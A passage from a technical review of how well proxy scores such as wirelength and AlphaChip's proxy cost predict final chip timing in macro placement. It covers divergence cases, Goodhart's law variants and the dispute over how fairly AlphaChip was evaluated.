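Chen and Han used RTLMP, the macro placer in OpenROAD, to make 20 placements of each of ten ChiPBench circuits with between 10 and 132 macros. RTLMP minimises a weighted sum of six terms, including wirelength and wasted space. One placement used the default weights, twelve set a single weight very high or very low, and seven changed several weights together. They ran all 200 placements to the end of detailed routing and recorded the timing along the way. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each intermediate score and the final worst negative slack (WNS).

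| Score | Average correlation | Lowest and highest circuit | Average time per placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPWL | −0.03 | −0.21 to 0.14 | under 1 minute |
| Timing before clock tree synthesis | 0.05 | −0.14 to 0.22 | 5 minutes |
| Timing after clock tree synthesis | 0.38 | −0.31 to 0.83 | 8 minutes |
| Timing after global routing | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.94 | 12 minutes |
| Timing after detailed routing | 1 by definition | 1 by definition | 3.7 hours |

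Surprisingly, the timing estimate made before clock tree synthesis ranks the layouts hardly better than wirelength does, even though timing is the quantity of interest. Adding a timing term to a reward therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement if the term comes from too early in the design flow.

Timing after clock tree synthesis is hard to use for a different reason. Its correlation was 0.83 on a small processor block called bp_be but −0.31 on an Ethernet controller, so an engineer who tested it only on the first circuit might be misled on the second. After global routing, the correlation was high on every circuit, and the step takes about a twentieth of the full flow's runtime. According to Cheng and colleagues, the final figures in Google's *Nature* paper were measured after global routing, while their own were measured after detailed routing and repair. Chen and Han's result suggests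 that figures from global routing are a fair substitute for the later ones when ranking layouts, at least if commercial tools behave like OpenROAD.

With 20 placements, the standard error of a single circuit's correlation is about 0.23 when the true value is zero, so the individual figures for HPWL are weak evidence. The average over ten circuits is more precise, with a standard error of about 0.07 if the circuits are independent. The observed average is hard to reconcile with a strong overall link between HPWL and WNS.

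The main limitation is that all 20 layouts came from different settings of one placer, RTLMP. Because RTLMP optimizes for short wires, its layouts may differ less in wirelength than layouts from a policy in training, so the range restriction that weakens the AlphaChip study could apply here too. Chen and Han leave repeating the test with DREAMPlace layouts to future work. They also tested only HPWL, not AlphaChip's full proxy cost.

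### Timing varies more than the score does

The correlation may be weak partly because timing varied so much between runs. Cheng and colleagues' nine AlphaChip runs on the 7 nm Ariane had an average TNS of −160 ns with a standard deviation of 88 ns, more than half the average. The proxy cost averaged 0.949 with a standard deviation of 0.010, about 1 per cent of the average. Two of the layouts had almost identical costs, 0.964 and 0.965, but their TNS was −355 and −164 ns.

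WNS can jump even more abruptly, because it depends on one path. The clustering of the standard cells depends on a random seed, so Cheng and colleagues clustered the same circuit with five seeds and ran annealing on each version. Four of the layouts had a WNS between −95 and −104 picoseconds (ps), and the fifth had −398 ps. All five proxy costs were between 0.917 and 0.937. The fifth layout had the highest cost, but only by 0.014, and an engineer could not tell from that difference that its slowest path was late by about four times as much.

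These were different layouts, so part of the variation is a real effect of placement that a better proxy could predict. Another part may be noise from small chance events in the flow, which no proxy could predict. This noise would limit how strongly any proxy could correlate with the result. If it accounts for half the variance in TNS, even a perfect estimate of the predictable half would reach a Pearson correlation of only $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71.

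A tester can estimate the noise by running one placement several times with a trivial change each time. Cheng and colleagues found that shifting the clock period by 1 ps, or the chip's width by the smallest possible step, changed the layouts from the commercial placer and from RePlAce. If similar changes after macro placement move TNS by tens of nanoseconds, a low correlation is weaker evidence against the proxy.

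A more basic limit is that macro placement may have little effect on the slowest path. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026) describes a placer that rearranges macros for up to four extra rounds after receiving the routed result. On the processor swerv_wrapper, the worst paths ran between registers in blocks of standard cells. Moving macros could affect those paths only indirectly, by changing the space left for the cells. On such a circuit, even a good macro placement score would probably have a low correlation with WNS.

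*See it to Place it* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to improve macro placements, draws the stronger conclusion that macro placement should be judged mainly by HPWL after the standard cells are in place. It argues that final timing also depends on later choices about buffering, the clock tree and routing, so it doesn't isolate the placer's quality. It adds that many academic benchmarks lack the technology data needed to compute timing. This is a reasonable case for comparing placers by HPWL in research when the data are missing. It is a weaker case for using HPWL as a reward, since a chip company depends on the result of the whole flow. Keeping the later steps identical for every placement also makes it much easier to separate the placer's effect on timing from theirs.

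Chen and Han's figure of 0.86 means that detailed routing, the last and slowest step, mostly preserves the order of the layouts, so it cannot be the main source of the unpredictability. The order changes earlier, while the tools place the cells, build the clock tree, repair slow paths and plan the routes. The study does not separate changes that are predictable responses to the placement from those that arise by accident in these steps.

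### What a correlation is worth

A correlation is easier to judge when turned into an expected gain. Suppose an engineer has 30 finished AlphaChip layouts of one circuit and picks the one with the lowest proxy cost. The best of 30 random draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean. Under the bivariate normal model, choosing by proxy captures a fraction $r$ of that:

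$$\text{expected gain} = 2.04\,r \ \text{standard deviations}$$

The table applies this to the 2025 correlations, and uses the nine repeated runs to convert standard deviations into physical units.

| Post-route result | $r$ | Gain in standard deviations | Approximate gain over the average layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed wirelength | 0.59 | 1.2 | 18,000 micrometres (1.8%) |
| Power | 0.48 | 1.0 | 1.3 milliwatts (0.3%) |
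| TNS | 0.14 | 0.3 | 25 ns (16%) |
| WNS | 0.08 | 0.2 | 5 ps (4%) |

The proxy is best at predicting the results that hardly vary. Choosing by proxy cost gets more than half of the available improvement in wirelength, but that comes to less than 2 per cent, because AlphaChip's finished layouts all have similar amounts of wire. TNS varies enormously, so choosing by proxy cost would in theory improve it by 16 per cent, even though the correlation is weak. Much more improvement is available, since the best of the nine runs beat their average TNS by 100 ns.

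The timing figures are rough. Allowing for sampling error in tau, the expected change in TNS could be from a loss of 0.5 standard deviations to a gain of 1.0. The bell curve also fits TNS badly. TNS cannot rise above zero, but under the model, choosing the best of 30 layouts would improve it by 179 ns from the average of −160 ns, to +19 ns.

By the same arithmetic, an imperfect score can beat the exact one if it is fast enough to compute and correlates well enough with the final result. At 3.7 hours each, 30 full evaluations take 111 hours of computing, and picking the layout with the best measured WNS gains 2.04 standard deviations. The same time is enough for 555 evaluations up to global routing. The best of 555 draws lies about 3.07 standard deviations above the mean, and a Spearman correlation of 0.86 corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.87, so the expected gain is about 2.7 standard deviations.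 Millions of layouts could be ranked by HPWL in that time, but its correlation with WNS is near zero, so the gain in WNS would be almost nothing however many were ranked.

RL is a harder test of a proxy than choosing among 30 existing layouts, because training changes the policy so that it produces layouts with ever lower costs. These layouts may be unlike any in the original test, so a correlation measured before training has to be measured again on the trained policy's output.

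## Recognising divergence: cases where a better score gave a worse chip

A proxy that correlates weakly with the quality of the finished chip does little to help an engineer choose between layouts, and it can mislead. In two published cases, one from the ChiPBench benchmark and one from the San Diego group's assessment of AlphaChip, the layout with the best proxy score had the worst timing.

### The ariane133 processor in ChiPBench

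Wang and colleagues built ChiPBench because design tools could seldom finish a layout from the usual placement research datasets, so researchers compared placers by intermediate scores. The benchmark has 20 circuits, including general-purpose processors, graphics processors and AI accelerators. Each placer positions the macros, and the OpenROAD tools then complete the layout.

In the 2024 version of the study, AutoDMP had the lowest macro HPWL of seven methods on ariane133, the lowest HPWL after cell placement and the lowest congestion, but the worst timing, with a TNS of −1,914 ns. MaskPlace had the highest macro HPWL and the best timing, with a TNS of −245 ns, about an eighth of AutoDMP's. MaskPlace's reward also favours low HPWL, so its better timing came from a layout that happened to suit the circuit, not from a better reward.

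Timing repair is one possible explanation. The repair program works from estimates made before routing, so it may add fewer buffers to a compact layout with short wires and leave long delays on the critical paths, which are the slowest ones. An engineer could test this by repairing both layouts again with a larger safety margin and checking whether the gap closes.

### How typical the case is

The version of ChiPBench published at NeurIPS in 2025 still has 20 circuits and six AI placers, and it draws attention to two neglected factors, regularity and dataflow. *Re2MaP* (2025), which presents another macro placer, describes regularity as tiling same-sized macros with similar connections in neat blocks. Dataflow is the movement of data between macros through registers and logic.

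According to Chen and Han, the newer version compares every placer with Hier-RTLMP, OpenROAD's own macro placer, which uses the design's hierarchy and dataflow as well as wirelength. They report that all six AI placers produced worse PPA than this baseline. The table gives results for three of the placers as ratios to Hier-RTLMP's, so values below 1 are better. The averages cover five circuits.

| Placer | WNS, ariane133 | TNS, ariane133 | Congestion, ariane133 | Average WNS | Average TNS |
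|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAMPlace | 2.90 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.92 |
| AutoDMP | 1.44 | 1.76 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.76 |
| MaskRegulate | 0.60 | 0.24 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.09 |

AutoDMP again combined low congestion with poor timing on ariane133. But on the processor block bp_be, its congestion was 18 per cent above the baseline, the highest of the seven existing placers that Chen and Han list, while its WNS was the best, at 0.49. On ariane133, ranking those seven placers by congestion and by TNS gives the same order for ten pairs and the opposite order for ten, with one tie. The two metrics therefore seem almost unrelated, and AutoDMP's result there looks like an extreme case, not good evidence that low congestion harms timing.

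MaskRegulate, an RL placer with a reward for regularity, had a better TNS than the baseline on four of the five circuits, including a reduction of 86 per cent on black_parrot. Its mean ratio to the baseline is above 1 only because its TNS on ariane136 was 3.42 times the baseline's, although it did very well on the closely related ariane133. The arithmetic mean of ratios gives large losses more weight than large gains. The geometric mean, in which a doubling and a halving cancel out, is 0.60 for MaskRegulate, 1.37 for DREAMPlace and 1.53 for AutoDMP. Whether MaskRegulate beats the baseline on average TNS therefore depends on which mean is used, while DREAMPlace and AutoDMP do worse than the baseline on both.

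### Changing only the starting positions

*Mixed-Size Placement Initialization via Stiefel-Manifold Sequential Subspace Optimization* ran DREAMPlace twice on each of three 7 nm designs, changing only the starting positions, and sent both layouts through the same Innovus flow. This is a cleaner comparison than ChiPBench's, which is between whole placers that differ in many ways at once.

| Design | Routed wirelength | Power | WNS (ns) | TNS (ns) |
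|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | −2.3% | −0.2% | −0.175 → −0.263 | −276 → −473 |
| BlackParrot | −1.2% | −0.1% | −0.091 → −0.103 | −277 → −366 |
| MemPool Group | −1.1% | −0.5% | −0.127 → −0.150 | −679 → −440 |

At the end of the flow, the new starting positions had shortened the wires and saved a little power on all three designs. But the slowest path, which WNS measures, got slower on all three, and TNS got worse on two. If WNS had been equally likely to improve or worsen on each design, it would have worsened on all three one time in eight. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that shorter wires don't guarantee better timing, but weak evidence that they make it worse.

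*MacroAgent* (2026) found the opposite pattern. It removes overlaps between macros using algorithms designed by a language-model agent, and it also finished the layouts in Innovus. Its layouts had shorter wires than DREAMPlace's, and on average WNS improved by 43 per cent and TNS by 68 per cent. The paper attributes the improvement to the shorter wires, but the method also arranged the macros more regularly and left less dead space between them, so the comparison can't separate the effect of wirelength from that of regularity.

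### The BlackParrot processor at 45 nm

In the second case, AlphaChip's own proxy cost ranked the layouts almost exactly backwards. Cheng and colleagues ran six placements of BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros, through the full Innovus flow at 45 nm. The table lists them from the best proxy cost to the worst.

| Placement | Wirelength | Density | Congestion | Proxy cost | TNS (ns) |
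|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.054 | 0.711 | 0.936 | 0.878 | −3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.066 | 0.755 | 1.053 | 0.970 | −1,487 |
| Commercial macro placer | 0.050 | 0.882 | 1.066 | 1.024 | −356 |
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 0.096 | 0.790 | 1.132 | 1.057 | −1,203 |
| RePlAce | 0.050 | 1.049 | 1.153 | 1.151 | −868 |
| Human expert | 0.054 | 1.158 | 1.260 | 1.263 | −322 |

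The annealing layout had the best proxy cost but the worst TNS, while the human expert's layout had the worst proxy cost but the best TNS. The slowest path missed its deadline by 230 ps in the annealing layout and by 97 ps in the human one. The target clock period was 1.3 ns, so the annealing layout would need a period of about 1.53 ns and the human layout about 1.40 ns. The human layout could therefore run nearly 10 per cent faster.

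The difference came from many paths, not a few outliers. No end point can be late by more than WNS, so dividing TNS by WNS gives the minimum number of late end points. That minimum is about 13,100 for the annealing layout and 3,300 for the human one.

These two layouts have equal wirelength terms, so the 0.385 gap in proxy cost comes entirely from weighted density (0.224) and congestion (0.162). Yet all six layouts finished routing without design-rule violations. By the proxy's estimate, the annealing layout had more free space and more spare wiring tracks, but the human layout had enough of both. Cheng and colleagues similarly point out that AlphaChip got better congestion scores than the human expert on large designs, but its finished layouts were not noticeably cleaner.

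Part of the human expert's density penalty was also for crowding that never existed on the finished chip. The program halves the average density of the densest squares, so the human layout's score of 1.158 means those squares were about 232 per cent full, compared with 142 per cent for annealing. Components cannot overlap in a finished layout, but these scores reflect AlphaChip's rough, overlapping cell clusters, whose positions Innovus discards.

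The wirelength term also failed to capture a difference between the two layouts. They scored the same, but the routed wires totalled 28.9 metres for annealing and 25.9 metres for the human expert.

Of the 15 possible pairs of layouts, the proxy cost puts 2 in the right order for TNS and 13 in the wrong order, so Kendall's tau is

$$\tau = \frac{2 - 13}{15} = -0.73$$

Compared separately with TNS, wirelength has a tau of 0.20, congestion −0.73 and density −0.87, counting ties as neither right nor wrong. On this circuit, wirelength alone would have been a better guide than the full proxy cost.

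A result from one design is weak evidence, however. If the proxy were unrelated to TNS, a tau of −0.73 or lower would still occur in 20 of the 720 possible orderings of six layouts, or 2.8 per cent. Cheng and colleagues tested nine combinations of circuit and technology, so the chance of at least one tau that low would be about one in five.

The pattern is also weaker for the same processor in other manufacturing technologies. At 12 nm, tau over the six placements was 0.07. At 7 nm, annealing again had the lowest proxy cost, but its TNS was the third best of six. The human layout did well more consistently, with the best or second-best TNS in all three technologies, although its proxy cost was always above 1.1.

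Chance variation between runs could account for some of the ordering. Across ten annealing runs on the 7 nm Ariane, the standard deviation of TNS was about a third of the average. If BlackParrot behaves similarly, this much variation could easily reverse the order of the two AlphaChip layouts, but it is unlikely to explain a ninefold gap between annealing and the human expert.

### Why the score and the chip diverge

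The simplest reason a better score can give a worse chip is that the score omits a quantity that matters. *See it to Place it* defends wirelength as an objective because longer wires cause more delay, but only the wires on slow paths limit the clock, and neither AutoDMP's scores nor AlphaChip's show which wires those are. In the experiment with starting positions, Ariane's wirelength fell by 22 millimetres while its slowest path became 88 ps slower.

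A reward can also keep giving credit for improving on a requirement that the layout already meets. Once a router has enough tracks to connect everything legally, extra tracks help much less, but AlphaChip's proxy cost keeps rewarding lower congestion. Congestion has a weight of 0.5, so lowering its score by 0.1 improves the total by 0.05. On BlackParrot, the annealing program would have had to remove more than 90 per cent of the estimated wire to gain as much from wirelength. The proxy cost therefore rewards accepting longer wires in exchange for spare capacity.

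Spare capacity has some value because wires in an uncrowded region need fewer detours, and detours add delay. This may be why congestion tracked timing slightly better than the other terms did in the study of 30 AlphaChip layouts. The mistake is to reward a given reduction in congestion equally, however crowded the region is.

Sums and averages hide the worst case, even in measures close to the goal. On ariane133, DREAMPlace reduced TNS by 39 per cent compared with Hier-RTLMP, but its WNS was 2.9 times as bad. Replacing wirelength with TNS would add timing to the reward, but the reward could still improve while the clock speed fell.

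Finally, later tools can compensate for a mediocre placement. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* reports that its gains were smaller on two circuits where macros covered only 30.5 and 14.2 per cent of the core area, because the later tools had more freedom to recover from poor macro positions. Later tools can also leave a problem in place if their estimates do not reveal it, or undo a gain. According to the same paper, macro positions that minimise estimated wirelength can force the router into detours that the estimate did not include.

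### Goodhart's law

This problem is generally known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, and the chip cases fit three of them reasonably well.

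*Regressional* Goodhart arises whenever a proxy and a goal are imperfectly correlated. Picking the layout with the best score selects partly for good layouts and partly for layouts that score better than they should. Omitting timing has this effect because the proxy cost then leaves the length of the critical paths to chance. The loss from hiding the worst case in a sum is also mostly regressional.

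In *extremal* Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems with AI agents, compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and says the extremal kind is harder to foresee. Congestion is the clearest example in placement. Among messy layouts, the congestion score may well separate those a router can finish from those it can't. BlackParrot's six layouts were all past the range where the score is useful for this, so the differences between their scores no longer indicated which were routable.

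In *causal* Goodhart, a proxy is correlated with the goal, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of programs that learn to score a language model's answers, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. In placement, a layout that follows the dataflow may have both short wires and good timing, but a program can shorten wires in some other way without improving timing.

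*PlaceReasoner-Beta* also supports this reading. Its placer never optimised wirelength, but accounting for routability and dataflow made its routed wires shorter anyway. On the display controller vga_lcd, its total negative slack (TNS) was −38 ns, compared with −498 ns for OpenROAD's macro placer. The parallel with answer length is incomplete, because shortening a wire on a critical path does speed up that path.

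The way later tools respond to a layout also fits the causal variant of Goodhart's law best. A correlation between proxy score and chip quality, measured on one placer's layouts, reflects the repairs that later tools made to those layouts. The tools may repair another placer's layouts differently, so the correlation may not hold there.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the *adversarial* variant as someone with a different aim gaming the metric. A vendor who tuned a placer to win a published benchmark would be an example. Annealing and AlphaChip only optimise the score, and the ariane133 and BlackParrot results can be explained without gaming of this kind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses the term more broadly, for any policy that actively manipulates its proxy, and judges the models in its own experiments too weak to do so.

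### Uninformative and exploited proxies

Someone who finds a low correlation needs to know whether the proxy is uninformative or whether optimising it makes the chip worse. Optimising an uninformative proxy wastes effort, because the layout with the best score is no better or worse than a random one. An optimiser exploits a proxy when it improves the score through changes that damage the chip, so further optimisation makes the chip worse.

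*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows with a very simple model that the second outcome doesn't need an adversary. Let the measure $M$ be the goal $G$ plus an error $\xi$:

$$M = G + \xi$$

If both follow independent bell curves with an average of zero and standard deviations $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_\xi$, the expected value of the goal for a given score $m$ is

$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\xi^2}\,m$$

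When the error in the score varies as much as the goal, half of any improvement in the score is real improvement in the goal. Raising the score always helps, though by less than it appears to. The paper calls this a weak Goodhart's law.

The outcome changes if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, meaning that very large errors are more common than very large successes. The highest scores then come mainly from huge errors, and the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores, which is the strong version of the law. A proxy can therefore pass a correlation test on ordinary layouts and fail on the best-scoring ones. The six BlackParrot layouts are far too few to show the shape of the error's tail, but Chen and Han's 500 layouts per circuit might be enough for a first look.

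The existing measurements are mixed. HPWL looks uninformative about WNS, since their average correlation over ten circuits was −0.03. The BlackParrot results at 45 nm look more like exploitation. The three layouts from methods that minimised the proxy cost directly have the three worst TNS figures, and among those three, timing gets worse as the cost falls. But these methods differ from the human expert and the commercial placer in more than their objective. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues found that on the 7 nm Ariane, annealing reached both a lower average proxy cost than AlphaChip (0.926 against 0.949) and a better average TNS (−94 ns against −160 ns).

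A cleaner test is to save layouts at regular intervals during a single optimisation run and take each one at least as far as global routing. If the score improves steadily while timing fluctuates with no clear trend, the proxy is uninformative. If timing improves and then worsens while the score keeps improving, the optimiser has begun to exploit the proxy.

Chen and Han ran a test of this kind on their own proxy, a neural network that predicts timing after global routing. Starting from a finished layout of the processor swerv_wrapper, they moved the macros step by step in the direction the network predicted would help. WNS, measured as a ratio to the baseline's, improved from 0.82 to 0.76 over 20 steps, and the predictions followed it closely. After step 22 the true WNS began to get worse, because the layouts no longer resembled those the network had trained on. This is a mild case of extremal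 Goodhart, since in a separate comparison of run lengths, stopping at 30 steps gave 0.76 and continuing to 50 gave 0.77.

The right remedy depends on this distinction. Stopping early would have preserved nearly all of the gain on swerv_wrapper, but it does not help with a proxy like HPWL that carries no information about the slowest path, because the early layouts are no better chosen than the late ones.

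## Setting up a fair comparison: the dispute over AlphaChip

A placer trained on a flawed proxy can still be worth using if its finished layouts are better than those from other methods. Google says AlphaChip's layouts are better, while the San Diego group says older methods get better results with less computation. Much of the disagreement is about how to run the comparison: which methods to include, how much training AlphaChip needs, what information each placer may use, and when to measure the outcome.

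### What the *Nature* paper measured

In their 2021 *Nature* paper, Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that AlphaChip took less than six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable" to human ones in all key metrics. They first trained the policy on 20 blocks of Google's TPU chips (pre-training), then trained it further on each of five TPU blocks it had not seen (fine-tuning). Each block had up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells.

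The paper compared the results with the production layout of an earlier TPU, which Google's engineers had refined over several months, and with RePlAce, an analytical placer from UC San Diego. A commercial tool placed the standard cells around each set of macros and calculated timing, power, area, wirelength and congestion. The table shows the timing results.

| TPU block | WNS (ps): RePlAce | WNS: human | WNS: AlphaChip | TNS (ns): RePlAce | TNS: human | TNS: AlphaChip |
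|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −374 | −136 | −84 | −234 | −48 | −23 |
| 2 | −97 | −75 | −59 | −7 | −98 | −170 |
| 3 | −193 | −18 | −11 | −4 | −0.2 | −2 |
| 4 | −58 | −58 | −52 | −11 | −18 | −1 |
| 5 | −156 | −107 | −68 | −255 | −97 | −141 |

AlphaChip had the best WNS on every block, but its TNS was worse than the human team's on three of the five. Its layouts used less power than the human layouts on three blocks and up to 1.8 per cent more on the other two. The paper treats timing and congestion as constraints, and considers a layout unusable if its WNS is well beyond −150 ps or its congestion exceeds 1 per cent. All the human and AlphaChip layouts met these constraints, but RePlAce's layouts for blocks 1 to 3 did not. These results support calling AlphaChip "comparable" to human experts more than they support calling it "superior".

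AlphaChip had better WNS on all five blocks, which would happen one time in 32 if the two methods were equally good. This is reasonable evidence that AlphaChip has an advantage in WNS on these blocks, but the paper gives only one layout per method and block, and timing can change a great deal between training runs.

The six-hour figure covers only fine-tuning. Pre-training took another 48 hours on 20 workers, each with one GPU and ten CPUs. Mirhoseini and colleagues count a GPU as ten CPUs, so pre-training used 20 × 20 × 48 = 19,200 CPU-hours. Fine-tuning on 16 workers used at most 1,920 CPU-hours per block. If a team reuses the pre-trained policy on $N$ blocks, the cost per block is

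$$1{,}920 + \frac{19{,}200}{N} \ \text{CPU-hours}$$

The paper also compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, which had 2,880 CPU-hours per block, and said that annealing used more computing. That is true if only fine-tuning is counted. If pre-training is divided among the five test blocks, AlphaChip used 5,760 CPU-hours per block, twice as much as annealing. The two methods would use the same amount only if pre-training were divided among 20 blocks. Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, called it misleading to leave out pre-training time. Doing so is more defensible for a company that designs dozens of similar blocks.

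### Annealing and RePlAce as baselines

Google's annealing program could swap two macros, shift one to a neighbouring position, or mirror one. Mirhoseini and colleagues ran it 80 times per block with different settings and kept the best results. On average, these layouts had 14.4 per cent more wire and 24.1 per cent more congestion than AlphaChip's. Both figures are proxy estimates, and the paper gives no timing or power results for annealing.

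Other researchers at Google thought this baseline was too weak. In 2022, Bae, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues wrote *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*, which remains unpublished. They gave annealing two more kinds of move, a better starting layout, and the same computing resources as AlphaChip. They tested both methods on 20 TPU blocks and 17 older public circuits. According to Markov, the improved annealing usually reached a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in less time.

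Google declined to approve the manuscript for publication. Goldie and colleagues quote an internal review committee that found the manuscript's conclusions "not scientifically backed by the experiments". They say they gave the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip did much better than the manuscript reported and beat the stronger annealing. Outsiders cannot check either account of the TPU blocks because neither the blocks nor the scripts are public.

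The San Diego group therefore wrote its own annealing program from the manuscript's description. For the 2025 study, Cheng and colleagues improved it with a 1994 technique called "go with the winners". The improved program runs eighty copies of the search in parallel and, after each tenth of the run, replaces the other layouts with copies of the eight best. Other researchers have independently replicated these annealing results.

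The group developed its annealing further between the two studies but ran AlphaChip mostly on default settings. Strengthening a baseline is good practice, and using the defaults is defensible because Google's documentation recommends them. But a comparison can favour whichever method its organisers know how to tune. AlphaChip did have more computing resources. On the 45 nm BlackParrot, fine-tuning it used about 24 times as many CPU-hours as annealing, with GPUs converted at the *Nature* paper's own rate.

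RePlAce raises the opposite concern, since its developers wrote the San Diego studies and Google ran it for the *Nature* paper. Mirhoseini and colleagues gave RePlAce the clustered netlist and said this improved its results. Markov objects that RePlAce is meant to place millions of separate cells, and that clustering creates large objects that are hard to pack. Cheng and colleagues add that Google used a version that its developers deprecated in January 2021. But Google had submitted the paper in November 2020, and Goldie and colleagues say they corresponded extensively with Andrew Kahng, one of RePlAce's developers, about the right settings. Google also left RePlAce's timing-driven mode off for the *Nature* paper. This choice makes the proxies more alike, but the comparison doesn't show how well RePlAce could do on timing.

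### Commercial tools and their licences

The comparisons in the *Nature* paper included no commercial macro placer, although most chip companies would use one if they did not use AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues later disclosed that Google had tested AlphaChip against two leading commercial placers on 20 TPU blocks in May 2020. The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts by their final metrics, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings before anyone revealed which method had produced each layout. AlphaChip beat one tool by 13 to 4, with three ties, and the other by 15 to 1, with four ties.

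The blind ranking strengthens this test. If AlphaChip and the first tool were equally good, AlphaChip would win at least 13 of 17 decided comparisons only about 2.5 per cent of the time. But Google has not released the layouts, the metrics or the tools' settings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the commercial placers performed as well as they could. Markov notes that the lawsuit described below alleges that Google got better results from commercial tools than from AlphaChip before it submitted the paper.

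Goldie and colleagues say that standard licences prohibit publishing comparisons with commercial tools. Markov answers that researchers in this position normally compare against academic programs and don't treat small improvements as compelling.

The restrictions have loosened since 2020. According to Cheng and colleagues, Cadence and Synopsys began changing their policies in late 2022, which let researchers share their methods and results. With Cadence's permission, the San Diego group has published the scripts for its whole flow, and anyone with licences for the same versions of Genus and Innovus can rerun it. The group also publishes results for Cadence's Concurrent Macro Placer, but states in its paper that it does not benchmark the design tools themselves. Comparing one vendor's tool with another's may still be prohibited.

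Goldie and colleagues also argued that comparing AlphaChip with the commercial placer was unfair because the placer was closed-source software released years after their method, and could even have built on it. But Innovus already had the placer in 2019. Cheng and colleagues ran versions 19.1, 20.1 and 21.1 on the 7 nm Ariane and finished all three layouts with the same tool. The newest version's layout used 4 per cent less wire than the oldest's, but the oldest's had the best TNS. On this circuit, at least, later development does not explain the commercial placer's performance.

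### Pre-training

Goldie and colleagues' main objection is that the 2023 San Diego study did not pre-train AlphaChip. They compare this to testing AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, before it has seen a game of Go. The table compares the original set-up with the two San Diego studies.

| Choice | *Nature*, 2021 | San Diego, 2023 | San Diego, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released policy, plus the group's own |
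| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Data collectors | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Technology | 7 nm or below | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |
| Cell placement for the reward | Force-directed | Force-directed | Force-directed |
| Final measurement | After global routing | After post-route optimisation | After post-route optimisation |

The San Diego group left pre-training out in 2023 because Google had not released a pre-trained policy and had stated in its documentation for Ariane that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than the paper's. Goldie and colleagues reply that the code always supported pre-training, because pre-training only means running the program on several circuits.

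Google DeepMind then released a checkpoint, a saved copy of a policy pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, and Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned it on all their test circuits for the 2025 study. On Ariane at 7 and 12 nm, fine-tuning the checkpoint gave a proxy cost less than 2 per cent lower than training from scratch. On the larger BlackParrot and MemPool Group circuits, the proxy cost was 8 to 15 per cent lower wherever both versions finished training. On MemPool Group at 7 nm, training succeeded only from the checkpoint. Goldie and colleagues were therefore right that leaving out pre-training put AlphaChip at a disadvantage, especially on large circuits.

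The effect on the finished chip is less certain. TNS improved in six of the eight cases where both versions finished training, but a method with no effect would do at least that well by chance about one time in seven. The *Nature* paper doesn't settle this either, because it shows the benefit of pre-training only in training time and proxy cost.

Cheng and colleagues also tried their own pre-training. They made seven variants of Ariane by flipping the positions of its external pins or shifting them along the edge, pre-trained on those, and fine-tuned on the original. They were following advice from a 2022 paper by Google researchers, who pre-trained on different slices of the same block. In that paper, training from scratch took five times as long as fine-tuning to reach a high-quality placement. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training from scratch took about as long as fine-tuning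 either their own policy or Google's checkpoint, and the checkpoint reached the better final score.

Pre-training mattered more on a 532-macro, scaled-up version of Google's public Ariane design. Training from scratch failed, but fine-tuning succeeded with both pre-trained policies, reaching a proxy cost of 0.707 with the checkpoint and 0.772 with the group's own policy. Each run took more than 170 hours, however.

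The group's pre-training was also unstable. On 45 nm MemPool Group, it converged with sets of three or four variants but failed with sets of five or seven. At 12 nm, it failed with all five sets the group tried. Each attempt had only 50 rounds of training. Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained on 20 different blocks, so these failures don't show that pre-training on varied circuits cannot work. They could come from too little training or from something missing in the public instructions.

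Markov raises a different concern, that Google has not released the circuits the checkpoint was trained on, so nobody can rule out that a test circuit was among them. Such an overlap would make AlphaChip look better than it is, so it could not explain a poor result in the San Diego tests.

### Computing power and convergence

Data collectors are the processes that generate trial layouts for the policy to learn from. The 2023 study used 26, while Goldie and colleagues report using 512 for the *Nature* paper. The rerun used 256 but still had eight GPUs rather than 16. Cheng and colleagues argue that neither difference should affect quality. They used the same batch size as the *Nature* paper, 1,024, and Google researchers attributed the advantage of more GPUs to larger batches in the 2022 paper. The Google researchers also wrote that more collectors speed up training without changing the outcome.

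The gap in hardware was also smaller than the number of collectors suggests. The *Nature* paper describes 16 workers with ten CPUs each, so its 512 collectors apparently shared 160 CPUs. In the rerun, the San Diego group spread 256 collectors over five servers with 96 threads each. If a CPU in the paper means a single thread, it had more processing capacity for generating layouts than Google did.

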